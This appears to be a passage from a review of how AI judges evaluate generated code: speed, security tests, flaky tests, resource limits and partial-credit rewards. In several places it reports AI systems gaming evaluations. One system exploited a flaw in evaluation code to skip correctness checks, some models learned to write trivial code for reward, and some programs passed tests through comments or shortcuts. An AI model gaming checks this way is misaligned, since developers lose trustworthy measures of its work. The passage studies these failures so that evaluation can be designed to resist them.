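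For LeetCode problems, Rua and colleagues measure time by calling each solution repeatedly for 1.5 seconds. They ignore the first 30% of that time to let the system finish optimising the code, then divide the remaining time by the number of calls. They measure peak memory, the most the program holds at any moment, in a separate run because tracking memory could slow the timed run. In the example, `remember` is faster but has to store up to 100,000 numbers, while `compare_pairs` needs almost no extra memory.

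A compiler can distort a program's timing by skipping a calculation whose result is never used, or by doing a repeated calculation once and reusing the answer. To prevent this, Rua and colleagues combine all the results into a checksum, and in C++ they also stop the compiler from detecting that the input hasn't changed.

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote code for graphics processors (GPUs) and reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. The result was false, and the company later acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check.

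### How fast generated code is

In 2025, models were well behind expert programmers at writing efficient code. *EffiBench-X* (2025) tested 26 models in six programming languages, and the best reached about 62% of human efficiency. The gap was wider in large projects. *GSO* (2025) gives an agent a code base and performance tests for each task, and the target is the speed a human developer achieved with a real change. Leading agents succeeded on fewer than 5% of the tasks, according to Kadam. *SWE-Perf* (2025) also found a large gap between models and experts on whole repositories.

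Rua and colleagues found smaller differences among 13 recent models, but they compared the models with one another, not with people. Twelve of the models solved more than 90% of the LeetCode problems. The slowest model's correct solutions took 1.6 times as long as GPT-6 Astra's on average, and 3.6 times as long on the ten heavier programs. Many of the LeetCode inputs are small, so the 1.6 figure may understate some differences between algorithms.

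None of the other models wrote faster code overall than GPT-6 Astra, even though the most expensive one cost 2.6 times as much per correct LeetCode solution. Kadam, who also tested 13 current models, found that stronger models wrote cleaner and safer code, but not faster.

### Attacking the program

A slow program can also be a security hole. If a website used `compare_pairs` on lists from its visitors, an attacker could tie up the server for minutes with one long list. A judge can test for this by running the function on such a list with a time limit.

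*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses time limits this way in a benchmark of 119 small tasks. Every task has functional tests and security tests, and a program succeeds only if it passes both. The security tests send inputs designed to cause harm and check the result. For example, a test might check whether a visitor's text has changed a database command. For C programs, the benchmark uses AddressSanitizer, a tool that adds checks to the compiled program and reports when the program reads or writes outside the memory it should use. Without the tool, a program with this fault may print the right answer and show no sign of the problem.

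Functional and security tests need to run on the same program, because a program that does nothing can pass the security tests. Peng and colleagues tested a small model that other researchers had trained to write safer code. On separate benchmarks for security and ability, the training had made the model's code safer with no loss of ability. But on CWEval, which runs both tests on each program, the training cut the share of working programs from 30.8% to 15.4%, and the share that were both working and secure from 13.8% to 7.4%. The model may have learned to avoid security-sensitive operations instead of doing them safely.

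*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests complete web servers by attacking them. Its 392 tasks combine 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks. Security experts wrote the attacks, which use only requests that a visitor could send, so the same attacks work on servers written in any programming language. A successful attack proves that the program is unsafe. After the attacks, the system also searches the server's files and database for passwords stored without protection.

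Security tests can be as faulty as functional ones. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports an expert review of existing tests, many of which searched the program's text instead of running it, so a candidate could sometimes pass by adding the right comment. The experts rewrote the tests and checked them on a vulnerable and a repaired version of each program. The functional tests had to pass on both versions, while the security tests had to fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the repaired one. The security tests also had to fail on the vulnerable version when the repair was pasted into it as comments.

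### How much working code is secure

The table shows results for one model on each of three benchmarks. SusVibes, from *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tests agents on adding features that human programmers once implemented unsafely in real Python projects. LSCBench is from Wu and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Model | Works | Works and is secure | Share of working code that is secure |
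|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | GPT-4o | 80.8% | 50.2% | 62% |
| SusVibes | Claude Sonnet 4 | 57% | 11.8% | 21% |
| LSCBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 28% |
| LSCBench, with a security reminder | GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 46.2% | 53% |

On BaxBench, the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, wrote programs that were both working and secure 35% of the time.

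These percentages don't apply to code in general, because every task involves an operation that is easy to get wrong. LSCBench is also skewed towards vulnerabilities that needed large fixes in large projects. The six agents tested on it completed between 73.6% and 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but the best, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both functional and secure on only 25.1%.

Newer models have improved on the easier CWEval tasks. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models from seven families on the benchmark. Among the newest flagship models, the share of programs that worked but were unsafe ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Google's flagship models, the share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%. The share that were both working and secure rose by about as much, so the share that worked but were unsafe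 hardly changed.

Some faults have come back in newer models. On one text-search task, older models used a plain search, while the newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the user's text as a search pattern. An attacker can write a pattern that takes a very long time to match.

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), agents wrote secure code less often when the existing code was insecure, and more often when it was secure. A judge could therefore check new changes for faults already found in the project.

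### Attacks a judge would have to think of

Experts wrote or checked the attacks in these benchmarks. A judge that writes and runs its own tests has to generate the attacks itself, and the benchmarks don't measure how well it would do that.

One case from Wu and colleagues suggests that ordinary self-testing isn't enough to catch security flaws. Kimi K3 had to rebuild a service that imports uploaded files. It wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a fault in handling damaged archives. Its program passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because an uploaded file could make the program create objects of the attacker's choosing. Kimi's checks apparently included no such file.

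Some vulnerabilities are easier to test for than others. Across all six agents, 34.3% of attempts at tasks with memory-safety risks were functional and secure, compared with 2.4% for tasks where a server could be tricked into contacting the wrong address and 0.7% for tasks where a program could reveal private information. A memory-error detector works without any information about the task, and the judge can combine it with fuzzing. But no tool can determine whether a customer's address is private in a particular application, so the judge needs a rule, and the task descriptions in LSCBench deliberately omit such rules.

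Adding one sentence asking for secure code raised the share of solutions that were both functional and secure by 15.6 to 21.5 percentage points for three models, but by only 1.1 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Private information and wrong addresses remained near the bottom even with the added sentence.

A judge from a different company might notice some problems that the code-writing agent missed. For 44.0% of the tasks, at least one of the six agents produced a secure solution, while the best single agent did so for 25.1%. But these figures don't measure how well the agents would find problems in one another's code.

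### Judging speed and security by reading

Static analysis tools search a program's text for known dangerous patterns without running it. They can cover code that no test reaches, but small changes in how the code is written can easily make their results wrong. Suppose a website should redirect visitors only to addresses at example.com, and the program checks this with `host.endswith("example.com")`. An attacker can register notexample.com and pass the check. A tool may flag `endswith` but miss the same mistake written as `host[-11:] == "example.com"`. Peng and colleagues found that a rule of this sort missed insecure code and flagged a secure version.

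The tools also disagree. Kadam cites a study in which Bandit flagged 28% to 46% of a set of generated programs, while CodeQL flagged 9.1% to 17%. In another study, CodeQL found only 27 of 120 confirmed vulnerabilities in Java code.

A trained reading judge can consider more than fixed patterns. *Themis* presents a family of reward models trained on more than 350,000 pairs of programs, in which one program is better on a stated criterion. The user can name the criterion in the prompt. The table shows how often several judges picked the better program from about 8,900 pairs in eight languages, where guessing would be right half the time:

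| Judge | Correctness | Speed | Memory use | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis, 32B | 94% | 85% | 95% | 88% | 95% |
| Themis, 8B | 92% | 84% | 92% | 86% | 93% |
| Athene, 70B, a general reward model | 88% | 67% | 77% | 75% | 78% |
| CodeScaler, 8B | 87% | 61% | 72% | 73% | 73% |

Training a model to judge correctness doesn't teach it to judge speed or readability well. An 8B version of Themis trained only on correctness was right on 90% of correctness pairs, but 59% of speed pairs and 62% of readability pairs.

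The security score warrants some caution. About four-fifths of the security pairs are GitHub changes that several language models agreed were security fixes. Themis trained on changes collected in the same way from other projects, which probably gave it an advantage over the older judges. Recognising the repaired version in a pair is also easier than deciding whether a single unfamiliar program is safe. By contrast, about four-fifths of the speed pairs came from existing collections of faster and slower programs, and speed was the 32B model's weakest criterion.

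Misleading code can also fool judges that read programs without running them. When researchers altered pairs of correct and incorrect programs to mislead a judge, the 32B Themis model picked the correct one 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the programming language. Misleading comments don't affect an attack on the running program. But executing judges are slower, and a reading judge could be used to choose which parts they should attack.

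### Qualities that running the code can't measure

Running a program can't show whether its names are clear, its comments are useful or its structure is easy to follow. Replacing every variable name with a random letter, for example, wouldn't change the program's outputs or speed.

Automatic measures of readability, such as counting branches, are weak substitutes for a programmer's opinion. Kadam reports a study of 787,562 pairs of functions, one written by a person and one by AI, in which complexity measures added little once the researchers took length into account. Language-model judges can also be poor at rating readability. In another study, their scores had a correlation with human ratings of 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python.

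A judge can test one practical benefit of good structure, that the code is easier to change, by asking for a later change to the program and running tests on the result. SlopCodeBench, a 2026 benchmark that Kadam describes, makes agents extend their own solutions repeatedly, and the structure of the code got worse in 77% of the runs. This kind of test takes longer and its result depends on the agent that makes the changes, but ease of change matters to the people who maintain the code.

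### Combining the measurements

A judge that has measured several qualities may still need to pick one program. It could add the results together with weights:

$$\text{score} = 0.5\,C + 0.3\,V + 0.2\,A$$

Here *C* is 1 if the program passes the functional tests, *V* is its speed relative to a reference solution, up to a maximum of 1, and *A* is 1 if every attack fails. Three candidates might score as follows:

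| Candidate | *C* | *V* | *A* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and secure, at half the reference speed | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Correct and fast, but insecure | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The secure program wins narrowly. With weights of 0.35 for speed and 0.15 for security, the insecure one would win 0.85 to 0.825. The program that does nothing also gets half the points, which is dangerous when the score is used for training. Kadam found reports of models that learned to write trivial code when their reward came from a single automatic measure of quality.

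The alternative is to measure a program's speed only after it has passed the functional tests, as Rua and colleagues do. They compare two models at a time on problems that both solved in the same language, then use the Bradley-Terry model to turn the results into a ranking. They report unsolved problems separately, so a model can't rank higher for speed by returning wrong answers quickly. CWEval and BaxBench require code to be both correct and secure. A judge could also require both, and use speed only to rank the programs that pass.

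Judging each quality separately also helps. The 8B Themis model was right on 89.8% of pairs when the prompt named only the relevant criterion, and on 88.2% when it listed all five.

Requiring code to pass tests protects correctness only as far as the tests check it. Kadam tested a method that revised code to reduce static analysis warnings, but accepted a revision only if it passed the problem's public tests. The warnings decreased, but accuracy on the hidden tests of HumanEval+ fell by up to 9.94 percentage points, and a language-model judge rated the revised code lower for all four models. On newer contest problems, which the models couldn't have seen in training, the method made no clear difference to correctness.

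## Results that change from run to run

A program can pass a test and fail the same test a minute later, although nobody has changed either of them. Suppose a task asks for a function that removes repeated names from a list and keeps the rest in their original order. A model writes:

```python
def unique(names):
    return list(set(names))
```

The order of a Python set depends on hash values, numbers Python calculates from each piece of text. By default, Python calculates them differently every time it starts. For ["Ana", "Ben", "Ana"], the function returns ["Ana", "Ben"] in about half of runs and ["Ben", "Ana"] in the rest. A judge that runs this test once has about an even chance of accepting the faulty function.

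Testers call a test flaky if it can both pass and fail on unchanged code. In this case the program is at fault. If the task allowed the names in any order, the program would be correct and the test would be at fault.

### Why results change

Luo, Hariri and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests*, examined 201 code changes that had probably fixed a flaky test. The changes came from 51 open-source projects, most of them written in Java. The researchers identified the cause in 161 cases:

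| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not waiting properly | 46% | A test allows a server two seconds to respond, but it sometimes takes longer |
| Concurrency | 20% | One part of a program changes a table while another part is reading it |
| Test order | 12% | A test reads a file that another test should have written first |
| Resource leaks | 7% | A program never releases its database connections |
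| Network | 6% | A remote connection fails |
| Time | 3% | Midnight passes during the test |
| Files | 2% | A file is still open when another test needs it |
| Random numbers | 2% | A random number happens to be 0 |
| Floating-point arithmetic | 2% | Rounding changes the result |
| Unordered collections | 1% | The code assumes that a set has a fixed order |

Lam, Muşlu and colleagues (2020) found that improper waiting was also the most common cause of flaky tests in Microsoft's projects. The main causes differ in Python. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (Leal, Silva and Teixeira, 2026) cites a study of 7,571 flaky Python tests in which 59% depended on test order and 28% on infrastructure.

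An intermittent failure can still reveal a real bug. In 24% of the cases that Luo and colleagues studied, developers changed the program rather than just the test, and 94% of those changes fixed a bug in the program. A judge that dismissed every intermittent failure as noise would miss such bugs.

The machine running the tests can also affect the result. Leal and colleagues describe a test that pauses for one second and requires a timer to be accurate to within 10 milliseconds. It passed 100 out of 100 times on an idle machine, but failed 6 out of 100 times when other work kept the processor busy. A program that takes 1.9 seconds under a two-second limit can likewise pass on one run and fail on another.

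A test can also be flaky on one computer and stable on another. Leal and colleagues took 137 Python tests that other researchers had found to be flaky and ran them 100 times normally and 100 times under heavy load. Fewer than half gave mixed results under either condition. Luo and colleagues judged that 96% of their flaky tests could fail on any platform, which is compatible with this result because a failure that is possible everywhere may be extremely rare on some machines. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) argues that flakiness isn't a fixed property of a test's code and that predictions should account for the execution environment.

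A test may pass on every run until a library it uses releases an update, and then fail on every run after that.

### How small failure rates add up

If each of 50 independent tests wrongly failed a correct program 0.5% of the time, a judge that required every test to pass would reject that program in about 22% of its runs ($1 - 0.995^{50}$). The repository tasks in SWT-Bench have about 123 existing tests on average, and at the same failure rate a correct patch would fail at least one of them 46% of the time.

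Luo and colleagues report that Google's test system recorded an average of 1.6 million test failures a day, about 73,000 of them from flaky tests.

### Removing the causes

If a program uses random numbers, the judge can fix the seed, the starting value from which the computer calculates them, so that every run gets the same sequence. It can also replace the computer's clock with a fixed date and time. But a fixed seed can hide a bug. If the judge fixes Python's hash seed, `unique` will return the same list every time, and that list may be correct only by luck. The judge should therefore try several seeds and record them so that it can repeat any failure.

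A test that needs a server should wait until the server responds, up to a generous limit, instead of pausing for a fixed time. Luo and colleagues found that 23 of 42 fixes of this kind removed the flakiness completely, while none of the 20 fixes that added or lengthened a pause did.

Developers keep software versions from changing by packaging a program in a container with the system files and libraries it needs, and pinning the exact version of everything inside. This doesn't help if the program still downloads something from outside. Nine of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench (2026) changed despite pinned containers because they relied on outside software or services. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also freezes a copy of every package a training task may install, and replays a recorded response if a test contacts a website.

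Pinning can also make a judge reject correct programs. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran 11 Go tasks without network access, supplying only the packages that the reference solutions needed. The reference solutions all passed, but six of 15 other patches that the benchmark had accepted failed every time because they needed different package versions. All six passed once the researchers supplied those versions. The researchers deliberately chose tasks where this could happen, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is.

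Floating-point numbers, which computers use for decimals, need some tolerance. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A program that adds numbers in parallel may add them in a different order each time, so its result can vary slightly. Instead of requiring the output *a* to equal the expected value *b* exactly, a test can require

$$|a - b| \le \max\big(r \cdot \max(|a|, |b|),\ t\big)$$

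where *r* is a relative tolerance, which allows larger errors for larger numbers, and *t* is an absolute tolerance for results near zero. Both should be small. With *t* = 0.5, the faulty median function would pass with 3 instead of 2.5.

If a task has several right answers, the judge needs a checker, a program that decides whether an output meets the task's conditions. If the order of the names didn't matter, the checker could sort both lists before comparing them. Ye and colleagues have an agent review every test for their training tasks and remove requirements that the task doesn't state, such as a particular order or exact wording.

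### The price of running a test again

Some flakiness remains after all this, so many systems run failed tests again. Suppose the judge allows three runs of each test. The table compares several rules for a correct program with 50 tests that each fail wrongly 0.5% of the time, and for a faulty program that fails one test in half of its runs:

| A test counts as passed if it passes | Correct program rejected | Faulty program accepted |
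|---|---|---|
| its only run | 22% | 50% |
| any of three runs | less than 0.001% | 87.5% |
| at least two of three runs | 0.4% | 50% |
| all three runs | 53% | 12.5% |

Running a test three times and accepting a pass in any run almost eliminates false rejections, but a faulty program that fails half the time would be rejected only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). With more reruns, even faults that appear in most runs can get through. Luo and colleagues report that Google reran a failed test ten times and labelled it flaky if it passed at least once. Under that rule, a test that fails in 90% of runs because of a real fault would be labelled flaky about 65% of the time.

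Ding and colleagues saw a Python patch pass one run and fail all the others under identical conditions. The benchmark had officially rejected the patch, but a judge that required only one passing run would have accepted it.

These calculations assume that each run is independent. If a test depends on a website that is down for an hour, every rerun during that hour will fail too.

A few passes don't show that a test is stable. A judge would need to run a test that fails 0.5% of the time about 600 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once. Leal and colleagues cite an estimate of about 170 runs for flaky Python tests in general.

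Rerunning a test to find out why it failed is better than rerunning it to take the majority result. The judge can run the same test 20 times on both the candidate and a simple solution that it wrote itself. If the simple solution always passes and the candidate fails about half the time, the environment is probably not the cause. The judge can then check that the test is valid and, if it is, reject the candidate, since a correct program should pass every time.

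### Memory, processor and time limits

The resources available to a coding agent can affect its score as much as the choice of model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports scores for the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones.

The strictest setting gave each container exactly the recommended resources and stopped any container that exceeded them, even briefly. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks under this setting. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount cut this to 2.1%, but the score didn't change significantly, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway.

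Removing the limits reduced infrastructure errors by another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4 points, because the agent could now use methods that needed more memory. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing several large Python libraries, which uses up all the memory under a tight limit before they write any code. Other models write the necessary mathematics themselves and need much less memory. The limit therefore partly determines which skill the benchmark measures.

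The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of differences under 3 points between models unless the resource settings are known to match.

Terminal-Bench has since changed its limits. Version 2.1 corrected eight tasks that had too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set new limits and gave every task eight hours, which the leading models rarely or never use up. Its version numbers now show whether a change requires new runs, only new grading, or neither.

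Processor limits seem to matter much less once the code has been written. Ding and colleagues reran the tests for 1,929 old attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one. Only two attempts gave mixed results.

Changes in the environment had a larger effect. For 23 attempts (1.2%), all six reruns contradicted the original verdict. Nine had tests that needed a web page the isolated containers couldn't reach, and seven followed a change to the list of required tests. The other seven had no clear cause, and their disagreement disappeared on a second computer. Rebuilding the containers changed 16 verdicts.

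A judge that only runs a fixed set of tests on finished code resembles Ding and colleagues' setup. Resource limits probably matter more for a judge that also installs the project and writes its own tests, because it is more like Anthropic's agents.

The tests in SWE-bench Verified had also been checked extensively. Li and colleagues ran the reference solution for each of their candidate training tasks three times, with different random seeds and test orders, and dropped any task whose results varied. This removed 6.8% of the tasks from the SWE-Gym collection and 9.4% from SWE-rebench. Three runs can still miss unreliable tests, since a set of tests that wrongly fails 22% of the time would pass all three runs about 47% of the time.

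Some tasks can't be run reliably. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, infrastructure problems led OpenAI to test its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

### Different verdicts on the same program

A judge can also give different verdicts on a program that behaves the same way every time. The faulty median function always returns 3 for [1, 3, 2, 5]. Suppose that in 70% of its reviews, a judge writes a test that exposes the fault. It rejects the function in those reviews and accepts it in the other 30%, so two reviews agree only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

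To separate the two kinds of variation, a developer can rerun one set of tests many times, then ask the judge to write new sets for the same program. Let *V* be 1 if the judge accepts the program and 0 if it rejects it, and let *T* be the set of tests. The variance of the verdict has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(V) = \mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(V \mid T)] + \text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[V \mid T])$$

The first part is the variance in the verdict when the tests stay the same, which comes from the program and its environment. The second is the variance that comes from the judge writing different tests. For the median function, the first part is 0 and the second is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. For `unique`, if the judge always writes the same test, the first part is 0.25 and the second is 0.

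Rerunning a finished verifier, as Yin and colleagues do to check the official ones in VerifierBench, measures only the variation from executing the same tests again. It misses the variation from writing new tests, which can be large. For one Django problem, only one of GPT-6-astra's four verifiers was faulty.

*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) defines a consistency rate for judges that read code. The rate is the share of cases in which a judge gives the same verdict twice, in separate conversations with the same prompt and settings. A judge that always picks the first program would score 100%, so the rate is useful only alongside accuracy. The programs also have to stay in the same order, because order can affect the verdict. One small model, Qwen3-4B, picked the correct program 67.5% of the time when it came first and 75.4% when it came second.

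*Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) measured how often language models changed their verdicts on whether tests were flaky. Three models each read and classified the tests three times. Up to 25% of the verdicts changed between two repetitions, depending on the model, the prompt and the set of tests. These models didn't run any code, so the figures may not apply to judges that run tests.

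The output of the model that writes the code also varies, which matters when developers measure a judge by how much it improves an agent's score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. An agent's score from a single attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which attempt the researchers used. Considerable variation remained even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model always choose its most likely next word. An apparent gain of two or three points from a new judge could therefore be due to chance, and developers would need to repeat the whole experiment to find out.

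Repeated reviews can also make verdicts more reliable. If the judge exposes the faulty median function in 70% of its reviews, a majority vote of three reviews will reject it 78% of the time. But a judge that runs tests needs only one valid counterexample to reject the function, and at least one of the three reviews will find one 97% of the time. Each extra review also gives the judge another chance to write an invalid test.

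## Partial credit for code that fails only some tests

A program that fails one test out of twenty is wrong, but it may need only one more line of code. With all-or-nothing scoring, a judge gives a program 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. The alternative is the pass fraction, which is the share of tests the program passes, or 0.95 in this example.

Suppose the task is again to find the median of a list, but this time it says that empty input should give None. One program uses a sound method but crashes on empty input. Another handles empty input but returns the upper middle number for lists of even length, so it is wrong for about half of ordinary lists. The test suite contains 17 lists of odd length, two of even length and one empty list. The last column shows what happens if the tester replaces two of the odd-length lists with an empty tuple and an empty set:

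| Program | One empty input | Three empty inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sound method, crashes on empty input | 19 of 20 (95%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Wrong for lists of even length | 18 of 20 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |

Suppose one program's logic is wrong and another program is correct except on empty input. Under partial credit, the first program passes 90% of the tests because most of them are easy. It scores higher than the second if the suite repeats the empty-input test, although neither program has changed. All-or-nothing scoring gives both programs 0 because each fails at least one test.

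If the tests are right, all-or-nothing scoring makes sense for deciding whether to accept a program, because the user needs code that works. In training, however, a model can also learn from failed attempts.

### When every attempt fails

In the group-relative training described in the opening section, an attempt's advantage is $A_i = (R_i - \text{mean}(R)) / (\text{std}(R) + \varepsilon)$, where the small constant ε prevents division by zero. If eight programs all fail under a binary (all-or-nothing) reward, every $R_i$ equals the mean, so every advantage is 0. The model learns nothing from the task, however close some of the programs came. The pass fraction gives the same eight programs different advantages:

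| Pass fraction | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage, binary reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage, pass fraction | +1.96 | +0.65 | +0.22 | +0.22 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −1.09 | −1.53 |

The formula can also exaggerate small differences. If seven programs pass 10% of the tests and one passes 20%, that one gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a fully correct program gets when the other seven score 0.

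The pass fraction can reward guessing too. If a task asks whether a number is prime and seven of the ten tests use numbers that aren't, a program that always answers "no" scores 0.7. A real attempt with a bug may score less. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes a reward that gives even more credit to programs that do little. A program's score is 0.2 if its syntax is valid, rises to 0.4 if it runs without an error and reaches 0.6 if it prints anything. Only the remaining 0.4 depends on the tests.

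### Faster learning, but no better result

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared the two rewards with everything else held constant. They trained three models on about 3,500 programming problems, with 16 attempts per problem. They used GRPO, which follows the formula above, and RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other attempts without dividing by the standard deviation. The table shows the percentage of 403 new problems that each model solved:

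| Model and method | One attempt, binary | One attempt, pass fraction | 16 attempts, binary | 16 attempts, pass fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With GRPO, rewarding the DeepSeek model for the fraction of tests passed sped up its early learning, but the binary reward caught up. With 16 attempts per problem, the binary reward gave better results in every row of the results table.

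To find out why, the researchers took 392 problems for which none of the 16 attempts was correct. They made one small training update from those attempts and measured whether a known correct solution became more likely. On average, that solution's likelihood hardly changed. Some attempts pushed the model towards the correct solution and others pushed it away, so their effects largely cancelled out.

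In one problem, the program had to multiply all the numbers in a grid except one and give the remainder after division by 12,345. One program computed the full product before dividing. It was too slow for large grids but passed 84% of the tests. Another program was closer to the right method but had a logical error and passed fewer tests. Training on the pass fraction therefore reinforced the slow program and discouraged the more promising one.

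A judge could instead estimate how serious each error is. Li and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-R1 compare every failed program with a correct one and label the error. They counted a program as helpful if a small fix would probably correct it, and as harmful if it used the wrong algorithm, was too slow or relied on a shortcut that suited the tests. Of the 392 problems, 318 had both helpful and harmful programs. In 36.5% of these 318 problems, the best-scoring harmful program passed more tests than the best-scoring helpful one.

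The researchers used these labels only for analysis, not as a reward. Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026) did use a language model's critique as a graded reward in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*. The trained model solved 76.3% of HumanEval problems, compared with 79.0% after ordinary training on test results and 78.6% before any training. This one small experiment doesn't rule out that severity scores could help, but a judge would have to estimate severity well.

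### Grouping and weighting tests

The International Olympiad in Informatics divides problems into subtasks, and a program normally earns a subtask's points only if it passes all the tests in it. For a problem that asks for the median of a list, the subtasks might be lists of odd length (30 points), lists of even length (50) and empty input (20). A program that fails only on empty input would get 80 points, and one that fails only on lists of even length would get 50, however many times the suite repeated the empty case.

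Someone has to choose those groups and points. *MiMo* (2025) describes an automatic method that groups tests by how many programs pass them. Under its strict rule, a program earns a group's points only if it passes every test in that group and in all the easier groups. Under its soft rule, a program earns an equal share of the group's points for each test it passes.

Another option is to weight the tests. *X-Coder* (2026) describes weights of 1 for ordinary tests, 2 for complex ones, 3 for boundary cases and 4 for stress tests, though it used weights based on input size instead. Weighting by type would backfire in the median example, because a test of an unusual input isn't necessarily more important. If the empty list counts as a boundary case and the other 19 tests as ordinary, the sound program's score falls to 86% and the wrong program's rises to 91%.

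Weights can also change during training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, measured how many of a model's attempts passed each test. On 53% of the problems in the TACO collection, more than 90% of the tests were already easy for Qwen3-8B, meaning that over 80% of its attempts passed them. Their method, VeRPO, gives a test *j* that a share $\rho_j$ of attempts pass the weight

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha \rho_j}}{\hat{N}(\rho_j) + \delta}$$

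where $\hat{N}(\rho_j)$ is roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate, α controls how strongly the weights favour hard tests, and δ is a small constant. Suppose 90% of attempts pass each of 100 easy tests and 10% pass each of ten hard ones. The hard tests make up 9% of an ordinary pass fraction, but with α = 1 they would carry about 69% of the weight. VeRPO combines this score with a binary reward, and in its developers' experiments it beat other rewards by up to 8.83 percentage points. Li and colleagues had less success with fixed weights based on difficulty, which gave 40.4% compared with 40.6% for a binary reward.

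The pass fraction is especially misleading for changes to whole repositories, because most of the tests already pass. If a project has 120 passing tests and two new tests for the issue, a patch that does nothing scores 98.4%, while a patch that fixes the issue but breaks three other tests scores 97.5%. For its repository tasks, *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* uses a reward equal to the fraction of failing tests that the patch fixes, minus the fraction of passing tests that it breaks, plus a bonus for a perfect result. Without the bonus, the patch that does nothing gets 0 and the one that fixes the issue gets 0.975.

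Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, group tests automatically. If several tests fail exactly the same patches, they count as one group, and patches that pass the same tests also count as one. If $d_g$ is the share of patch groups that fail test group *g*, the test group's weight is

$$w_g = \frac{d_g}{\sum_h d_h}$$

Suppose a model's three attempts at the median function are the sound program, the wrong one and a third that makes both mistakes. All three pass the odd-length tests, so those tests get no weight. Two fail the even-length tests and two fail the empty-input tests, so each group gets a weight of 0.5. The sound and wrong programs therefore both score 0.5, and repeating the empty-input test would not change these scores. The method cannot account for even-length lists mattering more to the user.

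CodeLift also scores the state of the project each time the coding agent runs its own tests. If the agent fixes the issue and later breaks something else, the steps that fixed it can still earn credit.

A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 38.30% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in one attempt after training with CodeLift, compared with 34.63% after training with a binary reward and 26.00% before training. When the reward was the plain pass fraction, performance collapsed during training. A version of VeRPO adapted to repositories reached 34.45%, about the same as the binary reward, although it did better on a second benchmark.

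### Assigning credit to part of a program

Even a good score for the whole program doesn't show which line is wrong. In ordinary GRPO, every part of a failed program gets the same advantage, so training discourages the correct lines along with the faulty one. Kumar and colleagues' Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment (EGCA) uses execution traces to find the line where the program first goes wrong.

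EGCA first separates out programs that crash or that differ too much from a reference solution. If one of the remaining programs fails a test, the system runs it and the reference on the failing input and records their variables at each step. A language model compares the records and finds the first step where they differ. The system then assigns the program's whole advantage to the code for that step.

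For example, a median function might average the wrong two numbers in an even-length list. Given [1, 2, 3, 5], it averages positions 2 and 3 (counting from 0) instead of positions 1 and 2, and gets 4 instead of 2.5. It sorts the list and finds the midpoint the same way a correct program does, so only the line that calculates the average is treated as faulty.

A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with EGCA solved 82.1% of HumanEval problems, compared with 79.0% for ordinary GRPO, a gain of about five problems. On MBPP, it solved 68.9%, compared with 67.4%. Training with EGCA took 18% longer.

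Under the published formula, a program with a logical error gets a positive advantage if it passes more tests than the average attempt. EGCA would then assign that advantage to the faulty line and make that line more likely. The method also needs a reference solution, which a judge doesn't have for a new request.

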